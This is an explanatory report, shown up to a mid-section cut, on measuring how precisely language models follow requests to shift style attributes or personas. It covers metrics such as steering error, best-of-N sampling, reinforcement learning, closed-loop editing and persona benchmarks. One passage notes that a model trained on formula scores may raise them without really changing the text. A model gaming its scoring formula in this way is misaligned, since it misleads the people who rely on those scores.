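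A slider is worth trying when the content is settled and the user wants to adjust a quality that varies by degree, such as formality. It helps most when they expect to try several versions or reuse the same template. Both ends of the scale should be easy to imagine. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had to push a slider for "professional" to its maximum before they could make sense of the middle positions, so it helps to show sample text at each end.

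Written instructions are better than sliders for facts, structure and exceptions. A warmth slider can't add the interviewer's name, move the warning about lateness to the top, or make only the last paragraph kinder. Written instructions are also quicker for simple tasks, according to eight of the 12 people in that study. A switch is enough for something that is either present or absent, such as a table.

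A team without access to the model's internals can still offer a slider by writing one instruction for each position, from "keep the tone neutral" to "be very warm". This takes little work to build, and the team can revise the instruction for any position that changes the text too much.

Whatever the mechanism, equal steps in strength may not look equal to the reader. Suppose strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce average warmth ratings of 3, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.7. On an evenly spaced slider, the last third would barely change the rating. A better slider would end at 2 and space its positions so that each step raises the rating by about the same amount.

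The text box should stay beside the slider. Before release, the team should set the slider to one end, type a request for the opposite, and check that the reply still changes.

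## Measuring how far the text moved and what else changed

A control can change a text too little, too much, or in ways the user didn't ask for. The slider studies mostly couldn't separate these errors, because they scored each preference as met or missed, or asked participants how well they had done. Chang and colleagues measure the errors separately. They ask a model to rewrite a text, for example to make it more formal and slightly shorter, and treat the original, the request and the rewrite as three points on a graph.

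### Turning texts into points

Each text has four coordinates, and a program computes all of them without an LLM judge.

| Coordinate | Based on | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade, from sentence length and syllables | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score, from parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | How far the text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive | 44.8 | 128.5 |
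| Length | Word count | 78 | 1,509 |

The first score approximates a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word has a grade of 6.8. The formality score rests on the observation that formal writing has more nouns and fewer pronouns:

formality = (% nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles − % pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections + 100) / 2

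To measure lexical diversity, the program reads through the text and divides the number of different words by the total number of words so far. When this ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program starts a new stretch and resets both counts. The score is the average length of the stretches in words.

These scores have different units, so Chang and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. They based each scale on the range of scores in 8,303 texts, after excluding the most extreme 5%. For example, a grade of 6.8 becomes about 0.4.

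### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

Call the source text *z₀*, the target *z\** and the output *ẑ*. The bars mean length, or distance on the graph:

steering error = |z\* − ẑ|

miscalibration = |part of (z\* − ẑ) along the requested direction| / |z\* − z₀|

orthogonality = |part of (z\* − ẑ) at right angles to the requested direction| / |ẑ − z₀|

Steering error is the total distance between the output and the requested target. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects, as a share of the actual change. Lower is better for all three, and a perfect rewrite scores zero on each.

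Suppose the graph has only two coordinates, reading difficulty and formality. The source text is at (0.4, 0.5), and the user wants a harder text that is no more formal, at (0.7, 0.5). In the original units, the user wants to go from grade 6.8 to grade 9.9 and keep formality at about 55. The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7), which is grade 8.9 with a formality of about 60.

The output is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.224. The user asked for a change of 0.3 in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.333. The text moved by 0.2 in both difficulty and formality, a distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.283. The change in formality was at right angles to the request, so orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.283, or 0.707.

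Other outputs for the same request show what each score leaves out:

| Output | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.7), the example above | 0.224 | 0.333 | 0.707 |
| (0.8, 0.5), too hard but no more formal | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.7), right difficulty but too formal | 0.200 | 0 | 0.555 |
| (0.42, 0.52), hardly changed | 0.281 | 0.933 | 0.707 |
| (0.4, 0.5), the source unchanged | 0.300 | 1 | 0 |

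Miscalibration is the same whether a text overshoots or falls short by 0.1, so a developer who wants to fix the control also needs to know which of the two happened. Orthogonality depends on the direction of the movement, not its size, so the fourth output scores as badly as the first, although its formality rose by only a tenth as much, too little for a reader to notice. The last output has no side effects because the text did not move.

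### The test set

The source texts are news articles, passages from novels, Reddit posts and summaries of television episodes, each 50 to 2,048 words long. The main test uses 64 texts with 32 targets each, for a total of 2,048 requests. For each target, the software picks three of the four attributes at random and shifts each one up or down by 0.1 to 0.7, as far as the scale allows. The fourth should stay the same.

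Because the shifts are random, rare requests such as "more formal but shorter" come up about as often as common ones. Chang and colleagues also weight the source texts so that the sample is spread evenly over the graph. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the points of real texts from points scattered at random over the graph. If the classifier gives a text a probability *p* of being real, that text's weight is (1 − p) / p. A typical text with a *p* of 0.8 has a weight of 0.25, and an unusual one with a *p* of 0.2 has a weight of 4, so the unusual text is 16 times as likely to be drawn. The scores were only slightly worse without the weights.

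The model receives each requested shift only in words. A template uses "slightly" for shifts below 0.2, "much" for those above 0.5, and no modifier in between. A typical request is to make the text "longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". Because "more formal" could mean a shift of 0.3 or 0.4, the scoring sorts requested and actual changes into the same bands and treats changes within a band as equal. The worked example skips this sorting step.

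In the main runs, the prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. An LLM judge flagged refusals and rewrites unrelated to the source, and a person checked them. This usually removed no more than six of a model's 2,048 rewrites.

### How close the models came

Chang and colleagues tested 16 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini, o3-mini, five versions of Llama 3, two of DeepSeek-R1 and three of Qwen3. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, at 0.429, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452. Picking a random level for every attribute gives an error of 0.770.

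Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. Returning every text unchanged would probably give an error of about 0.65, based on a rough calculation from the ranges of the shifts. By that estimate, a typical rewrite by the better models was still about two-thirds as far from the target as the original text.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested direction and the actual one. At that angle, a text changes about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one.

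Some of the unrequested changes follow a pattern. When Chang and colleagues plotted the requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites moved from easy and informal towards hard and formal. The two attributes usually go together in ordinary writing, as helpfulness and correctness do in NVIDIA's training labels. Steering error was 0.404 for requests that followed this pairing, such as "harder to read and more formal", and 0.535 for requests that opposed it, such as "harder to read and less formal". GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same gap.

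Models may add their own links between attributes, rather than only copying the correlations in the source texts. In a small follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B, which they call preliminary, Chang and colleagues looked at the changes that neither the source text nor the request could explain. Many pairs of attributes that rose together in the sources moved in opposite directions in these unexplained changes.

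Attributes that no formula can compute can also interfere with each other. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* tested three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters by requesting five levels of an attribute such as humour. GPT-4.1 then compared the five texts in pairs, and the researchers correlated its ranking with the levels requested. For humour in stories, Llama 11B's correlation was 0.81 when the prompt set only humour and 0.36 when it also set a level of persuasiveness. Qwen 14B's correlation fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the size of the problem varies widely between models.

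A ranking is easier to collect than a distance, and it works for humour or warmth. But it doesn't measure miscalibration, because five texts that are each very slightly funnier than the last would get the same perfect correlation as five that run from solemn to slapstick.

### Rewording the prompt or generating more drafts

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Some had the model plan its edits first. Others added specific advice, such as combining short sentences, or dropped the warning to change nothing else. Adding advice and dropping the warning together cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The warning seems to limit even the changes the user requested. Keeping it reduced side effects a little, but median orthogonality stayed far from zero with every prompt.

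The next remedy, best-of-N sampling, generates several rewrites of each text and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four tries, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one. Its orthogonality, 0.673, was also better than any model's in a single try. The small model could therefore produce closer rewrites than it usually did, so part of its failure was one of steerability rather than producibility.

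Generating more rewrites reduces the error only slowly. Each doubling of the number of rewrites (N) lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so going from 4 to 128 can't have lowered it by more than about 0.16. The method also requires a numerical target for choosing among the rewrites. If a user types "a bit more formal", the software would have to guess that target.

### Training on the error itself

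With reinforcement learning, the model generates rewrites, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chang and colleagues penalized each rewrite by its steering error. For each of 3,072 requests, Llama 3.1 8B generated 64 rewrites, and training kept the eight best and eight worst. To keep the experiment simple, they used only two coordinates, reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed only one of them.

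They then tested the model on 64 new texts with 16 targets each. The results are averages and aren't comparable with the medians above, because a graph with two coordinates leaves less room for error than one with four.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
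| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, and a single rewrite from the trained model beat the best of 128 from the original model. Almost all of the gain came from moving the text by a better amount. The paper's text gives the trained model's orthogonality as 0.121, but its results table lists 0.121 for best-of-128 and 0.160 for the trained model. According to the table, side effects became slightly worse.

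The last two rows show that optimising one score can make the other worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects almost eliminated them, but it missed the requested amount by more than if it had left every text unchanged. The model trained only on the amount more than doubled its side effects.

#### Copying the source

Before training, the model returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests, or 13.2%. A copy can't have side effects, so each of these failures gets a perfect orthogonality score. If that score is zero, the overall average of 0.147 before training corresponds to about 0.169 for the 889 texts the model did rewrite (0.147 / 0.868). The trained model never returned a copy, and it averaged 0.160. Among rewritten texts, side effects were therefore about the same before and after training, and perhaps slightly lower after.

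Before training, even the rewrites that weren't copies stayed close to the source. Average miscalibration was 0.986, compared with a score of 1 for returning every text unchanged. Sentence BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share, averaged 0.864 between source and rewrite before training and 0.529 after. Reports of low side effects should also give the share of texts left unchanged.

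#### Requests that go against the usual pairing

Chang and colleagues also gave the trained model requests that changed both attributes, which it had not met in training. They report that it controlled the two more independently, because orthogonality no longer depended on whether the request followed the usual pairing:

| Request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes up, or both down | 0.216 | 0.322 |
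| One up, the other down | 0.330 | 0.317 |

The gap in orthogonality between easy and hard requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because orthogonality got worse on the easy ones. It barely changed on the hard ones, which a user would want the training to fix.

In one published example, a trained model made a Reddit post both more formal and easier to read, as requested. It chose more formal words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, and the reading level fell from grade 6.0 to 5.8. The untrained model also made the wording more formal, turning a night out into a "nocturnal excursion", but it raised the reading level to grade 13.2.

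The four coordinates don't measure content. In the same post, the writer mentions "the girl i like". The untrained model's version calls her an acquaintance from high school and leaves out that the writer likes her, but none of the scores would reflect this change.

### Checking and editing in a loop

A developer can get closer to a numerical target without training a model by having software measure each draft and prompt the model to correct it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for generating reading passages. Each of its five difficulty levels corresponds to a range of school grades, such as 8 to 10, and the system averages the scores from four readability formulas to check whether a passage is in range.

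The first test used a single prompt with no correction for difficulty. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the target difficulty range in 31.6% of 38 passages, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 21.1%. The models controlled length much better, missing the target by 7% to 12% on average, though the system regenerated passages that were far too long or short. Passages for the two easiest levels were about two or three grades too easy, and those for the two hardest were roughly nine to twelve grades too hard. The models seem to have exaggerated the request at both ends, a miscalibration that software can correct.

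The correction works like this:

1. Code computes the grade and compares it with the range.
2. If the passage is outside, the model replaces words, restructures sentences or does both.
3. Code checks how many of the names, numbers and keywords in the source are still there, and rejects the edit if too many have gone.
4. Code accepts the edit only if it brings the grade into range or closer to the middle of it.
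5. The loop stops when the passage is in range, or after five rounds.

With the loop, GPT-5-mini hit the range in 92.5% of 80 passages, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 95.0% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 98.8%, after fewer than two rounds on average. The loop used between about 8,800 and 19,600 tokens per passage.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single prompt had to write a passage from a topic while the loop started from an existing one. The check on content is also weak. Zhou and colleagues point out that an edit changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass. And since the loop edits until the formula gives the right answer, a high success rate is close to guaranteed. That rate doesn't show whether readers would find the passages easier or harder, and Chang and colleagues' results have the same limitation.

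### Do the formulas measure what users mean?

Chang and colleagues conclude that current models "are not steerable". The same four researchers reached this conclusion earlier in a workshop paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (2024). It depends partly on how well the formulas match the words in the requests.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which Chang and colleagues use to measure reading difficulty, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula reached 0.37. Five language models used as judges had correlations of 0.45 to 0.56.

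Readability formulas can score a text as difficult when people find it easy. Most formulas put one summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome at college level or above because of its long words. People rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, perhaps because it explained that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease". A model asked to make a text easier might well add an explanation like this, and the text could then score as harder to read.

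*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared readability measures with five sets of human ratings. The rank correlation between a Flesch grade formula and the ratings ranged in size from 0.15 to 0.58 across the sets. Measures based on language models did better overall, reaching 0.73 at best. So a readability formula that is a fair guide for one kind of text can be nearly useless for another. Scientific summaries may be especially hard to score because so much depends on what the reader already knows.

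Chang and colleagues checked their four scores against the judgments of Llama 3.1 8B rather than people. The model picked which of two versions was harder to read, more formal and so on. Its choices matched the formulas 73% of the time on difficulty and on formality, 67% on lexical diversity and 84% on length, where guessing would give 50%. Length is a word count, so some of the disagreement probably comes from using a small model as the judge, or from asking it which text was more "verbose".

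A mismatch can also produce side effects that may exist only in the scores. When asked to make a celebrity news story much more informal, the trained model wrote that a singer was "totally getting roasted on Twitter". The story's reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6 because chatty filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. Under the formula, this counts as a large, unwanted rise in difficulty. Some readers would find the rambling version harder, but others would probably find it easier.

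This affects the training results more than the comparison between models. A model trained on the formulas can learn to lower the formality score by adding adverbs and interjections, whether or not readers find the text less formal. Nobody asked people to rate the rewrites before and after training, so part of the fall from 0.300 to 0.119 may reflect better control of the formula scores rather than of how the text reads.

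### Side effects that users may want

The scoring counts any change the user didn't request as an error, but users often expect related changes they didn't mention. Someone who wants a text "harder to read" may be picturing an academic article, and would find it odd if the vocabulary became difficult but the tone stayed chatty.

The main runs partly answer this objection because the prompt included an explicit instruction to change nothing else, which a rise in formality broke. But few people giving that instruction would want it followed even if it made the rewritten text sound unnatural. The test measures how well a model can keep everything else the same when told to, but not how often users would mind if it didn't.

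In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of short instruction that developers use. They collected 13 common style words from the prompts in 125 research papers and gave them one at a time to eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. An LLM judge compared each styled reply with a neutral one of similar length and chose the one that showed more of a given style. If the style word had no effect on that style, the styled reply would win half the time.

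Asking for one style moved the win rate for another by an average of 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. In everyday conversation, asking for "friendly" replies made them less professional in six of the eight models. With Gemma 4 31B, the judge found the friendly reply more professional than the neutral one in only 16% of comparisons. The effects were not always symmetric. Asking for "helpful" replies made them more outgoing, but asking for "outgoing" replies made them less helpful.

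Cho and colleagues say their results don't show whether any of these shifts is unwanted. Less professionalism might be fine in a children's app but not at a bank. When they tried to restore the lost quality, the requested style usually weakened. Prompts of the form "friendly but professional" improved the second quality by 28.5 points on average and weakened the first by 13.5. Activation steering and two kinds of fine-tuning weakened the first quality more, by 21.9 to 26.9 points. The link probably comes at least partly from what the words mean, since reassurance and good wishes make a reply both friendlier and less formal.

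### Whether the requests are realistic

Most people don't ask for changes to three attributes at once, and hardly anyone asks for less diverse vocabulary. Chang and colleagues searched logs of real chats and found requests about all four attributes, but for lexical diversity only the search term "repetitive" turned up examples.

Sampling requests evenly shows whether a model can serve any user, including one with an unusual goal. Product teams usually want to know how satisfied their current users will be, and for that they should weight requests by how often people make them. Reporting both figures is better still, because an average over common requests can hide the users whom the control serves badly.

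Some targets may also be impossible to reach. The software keeps each shift within its own scale but doesn't check whether one text can combine them all. For example, a target might require a passage to be much shorter, more varied and easier to read while no less formal. Best-of-N sampling proves that lower errors are possible, but the lowest achievable error is unknown and may not be zero, so it's hard to say how bad an error of 0.452 is.

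The results also depend on the scales. The length scale runs from 78 to 1,509 words. If it is linear, cutting a 200-word email in half, which most users would call a big cut, moves the email by only 0.07, less than the smallest change the test requests.

Finally, the models had one attempt and no feedback. A person who finds the text too formal can tell the model, and that may be enough to fix it.

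Overall, the evidence suggests that language models can be steered, but imprecisely. Given one instruction, models up to early 2025 usually moved texts in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount, and they changed other measurable attributes along the way. They did worse when a request combined attributes that rarely go together. It is still unclear how much of this users would notice or dislike.

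It's also unclear how far the result applies to current models. The code for the test, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, lists the models its developers have tried. These include Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Mistral 3, which weren't in the paper, but none from 2026, and no runs on newer models seem to have been published. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that small commercial models released since then still miscalibrate reading level, and Cho and colleagues' results suggest that side effects persist. Neither study tested the strongest models or used the same scores as the original test, so they can't show whether the median error has fallen.

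### Applying the method to another control

The three formulas work with any attributes a developer can put on a scale, including warmth. The existing code accepts custom attributes, though there is no documentation on how to add them. If the control acts on new replies rather than rewrites, the reply generated without the control can serve as the source.

Suppose ordinary replies to requests for interview advice average 3 on a seven-point warmth scale and 120 words in length. The user wants a 5 at the same length. With the control on, replies average 4.5 for warmth and 96 words. The developer rescales warmth from 1 to 7 and length from 0 to 240 words so that both run from 0 to 1. This puts the source at (0.33, 0.50), the target at (0.67, 0.50) and the output at (0.58, 0.40). Steering error is 0.13. Miscalibration is 0.25 because warmth rose by only three-quarters of the requested amount,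 and orthogonality is 0.37 because the replies also became a fifth shorter.

A few choices matter more than the arithmetic:

- Include every attribute that users would mind losing. A side effect that nobody measures scores zero.
- Set the scales so that equal distances matter about equally to users. In the example, a range of 0 to 1,000 words would have made the lost fifth almost disappear from the scores.
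- Generate several replies without the control and measure how far apart they are. A shift smaller than that may be chance.
- Calculate the scores for each reply before averaging them. Replies that are too long and too short can average out to the right length.
- Report the change in each attribute with its sign and in ordinary units, such as "24 words shorter". An orthogonality of 0.37 doesn't tell anyone what to fix.

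## Measuring shifts in persona and viewpoint

Users sometimes want a chatbot to answer from a different point of view, such as that of a cautious investor or a member of a political party. A persona is the set of traits or opinions that a model adopts in its answers. To measure a persona, a tester has to ask many questions and compare how often each answer comes up with and without it, because word counts can't measure it.

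### An index for persona prompts

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from short statements that express a trait or its opposite. "Risks are exciting" counts towards risk-seeking, and "I am cold and aloof" counts against agreeableness. They used 32 traits, with 300 statements for each trait and 300 against it, and set aside a third of the statements for steering. The test has four steps:

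1. Ask the model whether it would say each of a sample of test statements, and record whether "yes" or "no" has the higher probability. Half the statements oppose the trait, so a model that always says yes scores in the middle.
2. Put one or more steering statements in the system prompt as principles the model abides by.
3. Ask about test statements again. None of them appears among the steering statements, so the model can't do well just by repeating its prompt.
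4. Compare the two sets of answers.

Each set of answers gives a profile, which is a distribution over how likely the model is to show the trait. The index for steering towards a trait is

index = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here *p* is the unsteered profile and *pₖ* is the profile with *k* steering statements. *p⁺* is the profile the model would have if every answer showed the trait, and *p⁻* is the profile if every answer showed its opposite. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For steering away from the trait, *p⁻* replaces *p⁺* in the top line, and *pₖ* comes from statements against the trait.

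In a simplified example, each profile is the share of answers that show the trait, so *p⁺* is 1, *p⁻* is 0, and *W* is the difference between two shares. Suppose a model starts at 0.60 for risk-seeking. One statement in favour of risk raises it to 0.75, so the distance to *p⁺* falls from 0.40 to 0.25 and the index is 0.15. Three such statements raise it to 0.85, for an index of 0.25. One statement against risk lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20, for an index of 0.40 in that direction.

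The index has no target, so it can't show miscalibration. It also can't show side effects on other traits, because the test covers only the trait being steered.

### Little room at the top

Miehling and colleagues tested two models each from Meta (Llama), IBM (Granite) and Microsoft (Phi-3). Many of the models started close to one end of the scale:

| Trait | Lowest baseline of the six | Highest baseline |
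|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.856 | 0.990 |
| Politically liberal | 0.922 | 0.990 |
| Politically conservative | 0.504 | 0.668 |
| Extraversion | 0.505 | 0.923 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.390 | 0.582 |
| Psychopathy | 0.116 | 0.390 |

Llama 3 8B started at 0.990 for "politically liberal", so a prompt could raise its score by at most 0.01 but lower it by up to 0.99. The same model scored 0.584 for "politically conservative", so the two traits are separate tests, not opposite ends of one scale.

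With one steering statement, all six models moved further away from personality traits than towards them. Llama 3 8B had indices of 0.66 away and 0.20 towards, and Phi-3 medium had 0.45 and 0.23. (The published table puts a minus sign before shifts away from a trait.) The paper attributes the limited steerability to skewed baselines and an asymmetry between directions. Dividing each shift by the largest shift the baseline allows in that direction helps separate the two. The table does this for four of the models, but only roughly, because the average baselines cover all 32 traits while the published shifts are averages for four groups of traits.

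| Model | Average baseline | Shift towards traits | Share of room used | Shift away | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | about 90% | 0.56 | about 75% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.75 | 0.10 | about 40% | 0.31 | about 40% |
| Granite 13B | 0.72 | 0.12 | about 45% | 0.15 | about 20% |
| Granite 7B | 0.68 | 0.05 | about 15% | 0.16 | about 25% |

By this estimate, much of the asymmetry comes from where the models start. Llama 3 8B moved most of the distance available to it in both directions, so a better prompt could hardly raise its upward score. Granite 7B had plenty of room to move but barely responded. The raw index doesn't separate these two cases, so it makes both models look hard to steer upwards.

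Another solution is to measure shifts in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a share to the remainder. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that favours a young person over an old one in 60% of choices. A prompt favouring the young person raises this to 80%, a shift of 0.98 in log odds. A prompt favouring the old person raises the old person's share from 40% to 45%, a shift of 0.20. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is a shift of 0.70 and going from 50% to 51% is a shift of 0.04, so small changes near 0% or 100% still register. However, one or two changed answers in those ranges can produce a large score.

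Training probably causes the skew. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that even strong persona prompts worked poorly for agreeableness and neuroticism, and suggests that developers had already optimised the models to be agreeable and calm.

### What yes-or-no answers miss

Adding more statements usually moved the models further, and the more advanced models levelled off sooner. But the trend sometimes reversed, especially for Phi-3 medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest this may be because some models have defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training and can also contain long lists of examples.

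A few free-form answers show what the shifts look like to a user. Asked whether it often starts arguments, the unsteered Llama 3 8B replied that as an AI it has no personal interactions. When steered with one principle about ignoring other people's needs, it said "I love to stir the pot". The index would count this answer as a success, but the model seems to have turned one trait into a caricature, since someone who ignores other people's needs doesn't necessarily enjoy arguing.

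How far a model shifts can also depend on the language of the prompt. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted little with either kind of prompt in English but much more in Romanian and Chinese, while Gemma 3 27B shifted easily in all three languages.

If a persona prompt doesn't change a model's answers, the model may be unable to follow the questionnaire. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), persona prompts strongly shifted the answers of the three models that passed an attention check, but not of those that failed it. Before testing personas, a tester should therefore reverse the answer scale and check that the model's answers reverse too.

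### Answering like a community

Users ask for more than general traits. In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could answer like members of a particular online community. They chose 30 contrasting pairs of Reddit forums, such as Parenting and Childfree, and found topics that both forums in a pair discussed. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each forum with the forum names hidden. GPT-4o then wrote three open questions and two multiple-choice questions, and answered every question as each community would. The researchers repeated this four times per topic.

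A model wrote the answer key for the multiple-choice questions, so the answers are silver labels rather than gold labels, which come from people. The reported total of 5,552 multiple-choice questions seems to count each question once per community, since 347 topics with four rounds of two questions make 2,776, half that number.

The best of the 13 models matched the silver labels about 65% of the time, while the paper gives 81% for human experts. The experts were four volunteers familiar with Reddit. They chose between two answers, while the models chose among four, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The 81% also seems to come from a kappa of 0.815, which, unlike accuracy, corrects for chance. A model with 65% accuracy on four options would have a kappa of about 0.53. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 16 points.

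#### What 65% accuracy shows

A higher score suggests that a model is better at recognising the position GPT-4o found in a sample of comments. It doesn't show that the model represents the community, because members disagree. Suppose 60% of a forum's members would choose answer A and 40% B, and the silver label is A. A model that always answers A gets full marks, while one that answers A 60% of the time scores only 60%, even though it matches the split among members exactly. Comments are also an uneven sample, since some members write far more than others.

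Chen and colleagues found that, for nearly all the models, prompts with 12 sample answers on the same topic worked better than prompts with 12 on other topics. Adding the forum's name often helped further, but the two Claude models did best with the name alone, perhaps because they already had more information about the forums. Following the samples is a case of what Sorensen and colleagues call in-context steerability.

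The advantage of same-topic samples may be smaller than it appears. GPT-4o wrote three of the 12 samples from the same comments as the test question, and in the same response, so some samples could nearly reveal the answer. A stricter test would base the samples and questions on different comments.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject. On abortion, Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.2%, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.1%, which is barely above guessing. Music and technology were hard for all the models, perhaps because people's views on these subjects differ more in taste than in ideology. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

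### A person's group or their own answers

A forum name or a demographic profile (age, sex, education and so on) describes a group. Someone who wants a model to reflect one person can supply that person's past answers instead. *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at this, using answers from 18,339 people to US opinion polls.

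They used collaborative filtering, a method that also powers film recommendations. It gives each person *i* a list of numbers *uᵢ* and each question *j* a list *qⱼ*, and adjusts both lists to predict the known answers *rᵢⱼ*:

predicted answer = uᵢ · qⱼ, chosen to minimise the sum of (uᵢ · qⱼ − rᵢⱼ)²

Suppose the answers to a question about worry run from 0 for "a lot" to 1 for "not at all". If a person's list is (0.8, 0.1) and the question's is (0.5, 1.0), the prediction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.5, or "a little". The real lists each had 16 numbers. A small trained network then converted a person's list into extra input for the language model, in place of a written prompt.

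Li and colleagues grouped people with similar lists and found six clusters. In one, 88% of people said the Democratic Party represented people like them "not at all well", compared with 18% overall, but every cluster mixed people of different ages, races and parties. Steering with these personas improved results by 57% to 77% over the best alternatives, though the models are now very old.

More recent evidence also favours personal answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys and two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults. In the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to General Social Survey questions. The researchers withheld those answers from the model and removed other questions that overlapped with the ones being predicted.

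| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None, always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile raised accuracy by about one percentage point over always guessing the most common answer, and survey answers raised it by ten. Interviews don't need to last two hours, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

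The benefit isn't always this large. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested models on answers that members of a Dutch panel gave later than those in the prompt. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background details, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of past answers and the most relevant of those answers. It did worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, who probably have the most to gain from steering.

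The past data also has to be relevant. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from unrelated public data rarely did better than basic demographics, while those built from survey answers in the same field improved with more answers.

### When a persona is a stereotype

A model told to answer as a conservative or a Catholic may reproduce a stereotype instead of the group's actual views. If so, a strong shift could make its answers less accurate. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the version of a model that responds more strongly to personas can make its answers less like those of real people. Adjusting the temperature fixed most of this problem, but it did not fix errors about which group was more likely to give a particular answer.

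Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured stereotyping by comparing how much of the variation in answers group membership explained among real people and among models. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers, and larger models were no better.

Models can also make members of a group too similar. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two simulated Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time. Two real people with the same profile did so 4% to 8% of the time.

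Developers can still use personas despite these problems, because they can test for stereotyping. They can collect answers from real members of the group, withhold some from the model, and check whether it predicts them. Park and colleagues did this by comparing each simulation with the real person and with a prediction based only on demographics. Simulations based on a short self-description agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more than with the person. Those based on surveys and interviews agreed with the person 3.6 points more than with the demographic prediction.

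#### Swapping the profiles

A model can reproduce known differences between groups from the demographic profile alone, so checking only for those differences isn't enough. To detect this, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave 11 open models each person's answers to eight other questions, but paired them with a randomly chosen person's demographic profile. They then grouped the predictions by the profile in the prompt and, separately, by the real characteristics of the person who gave the answers.

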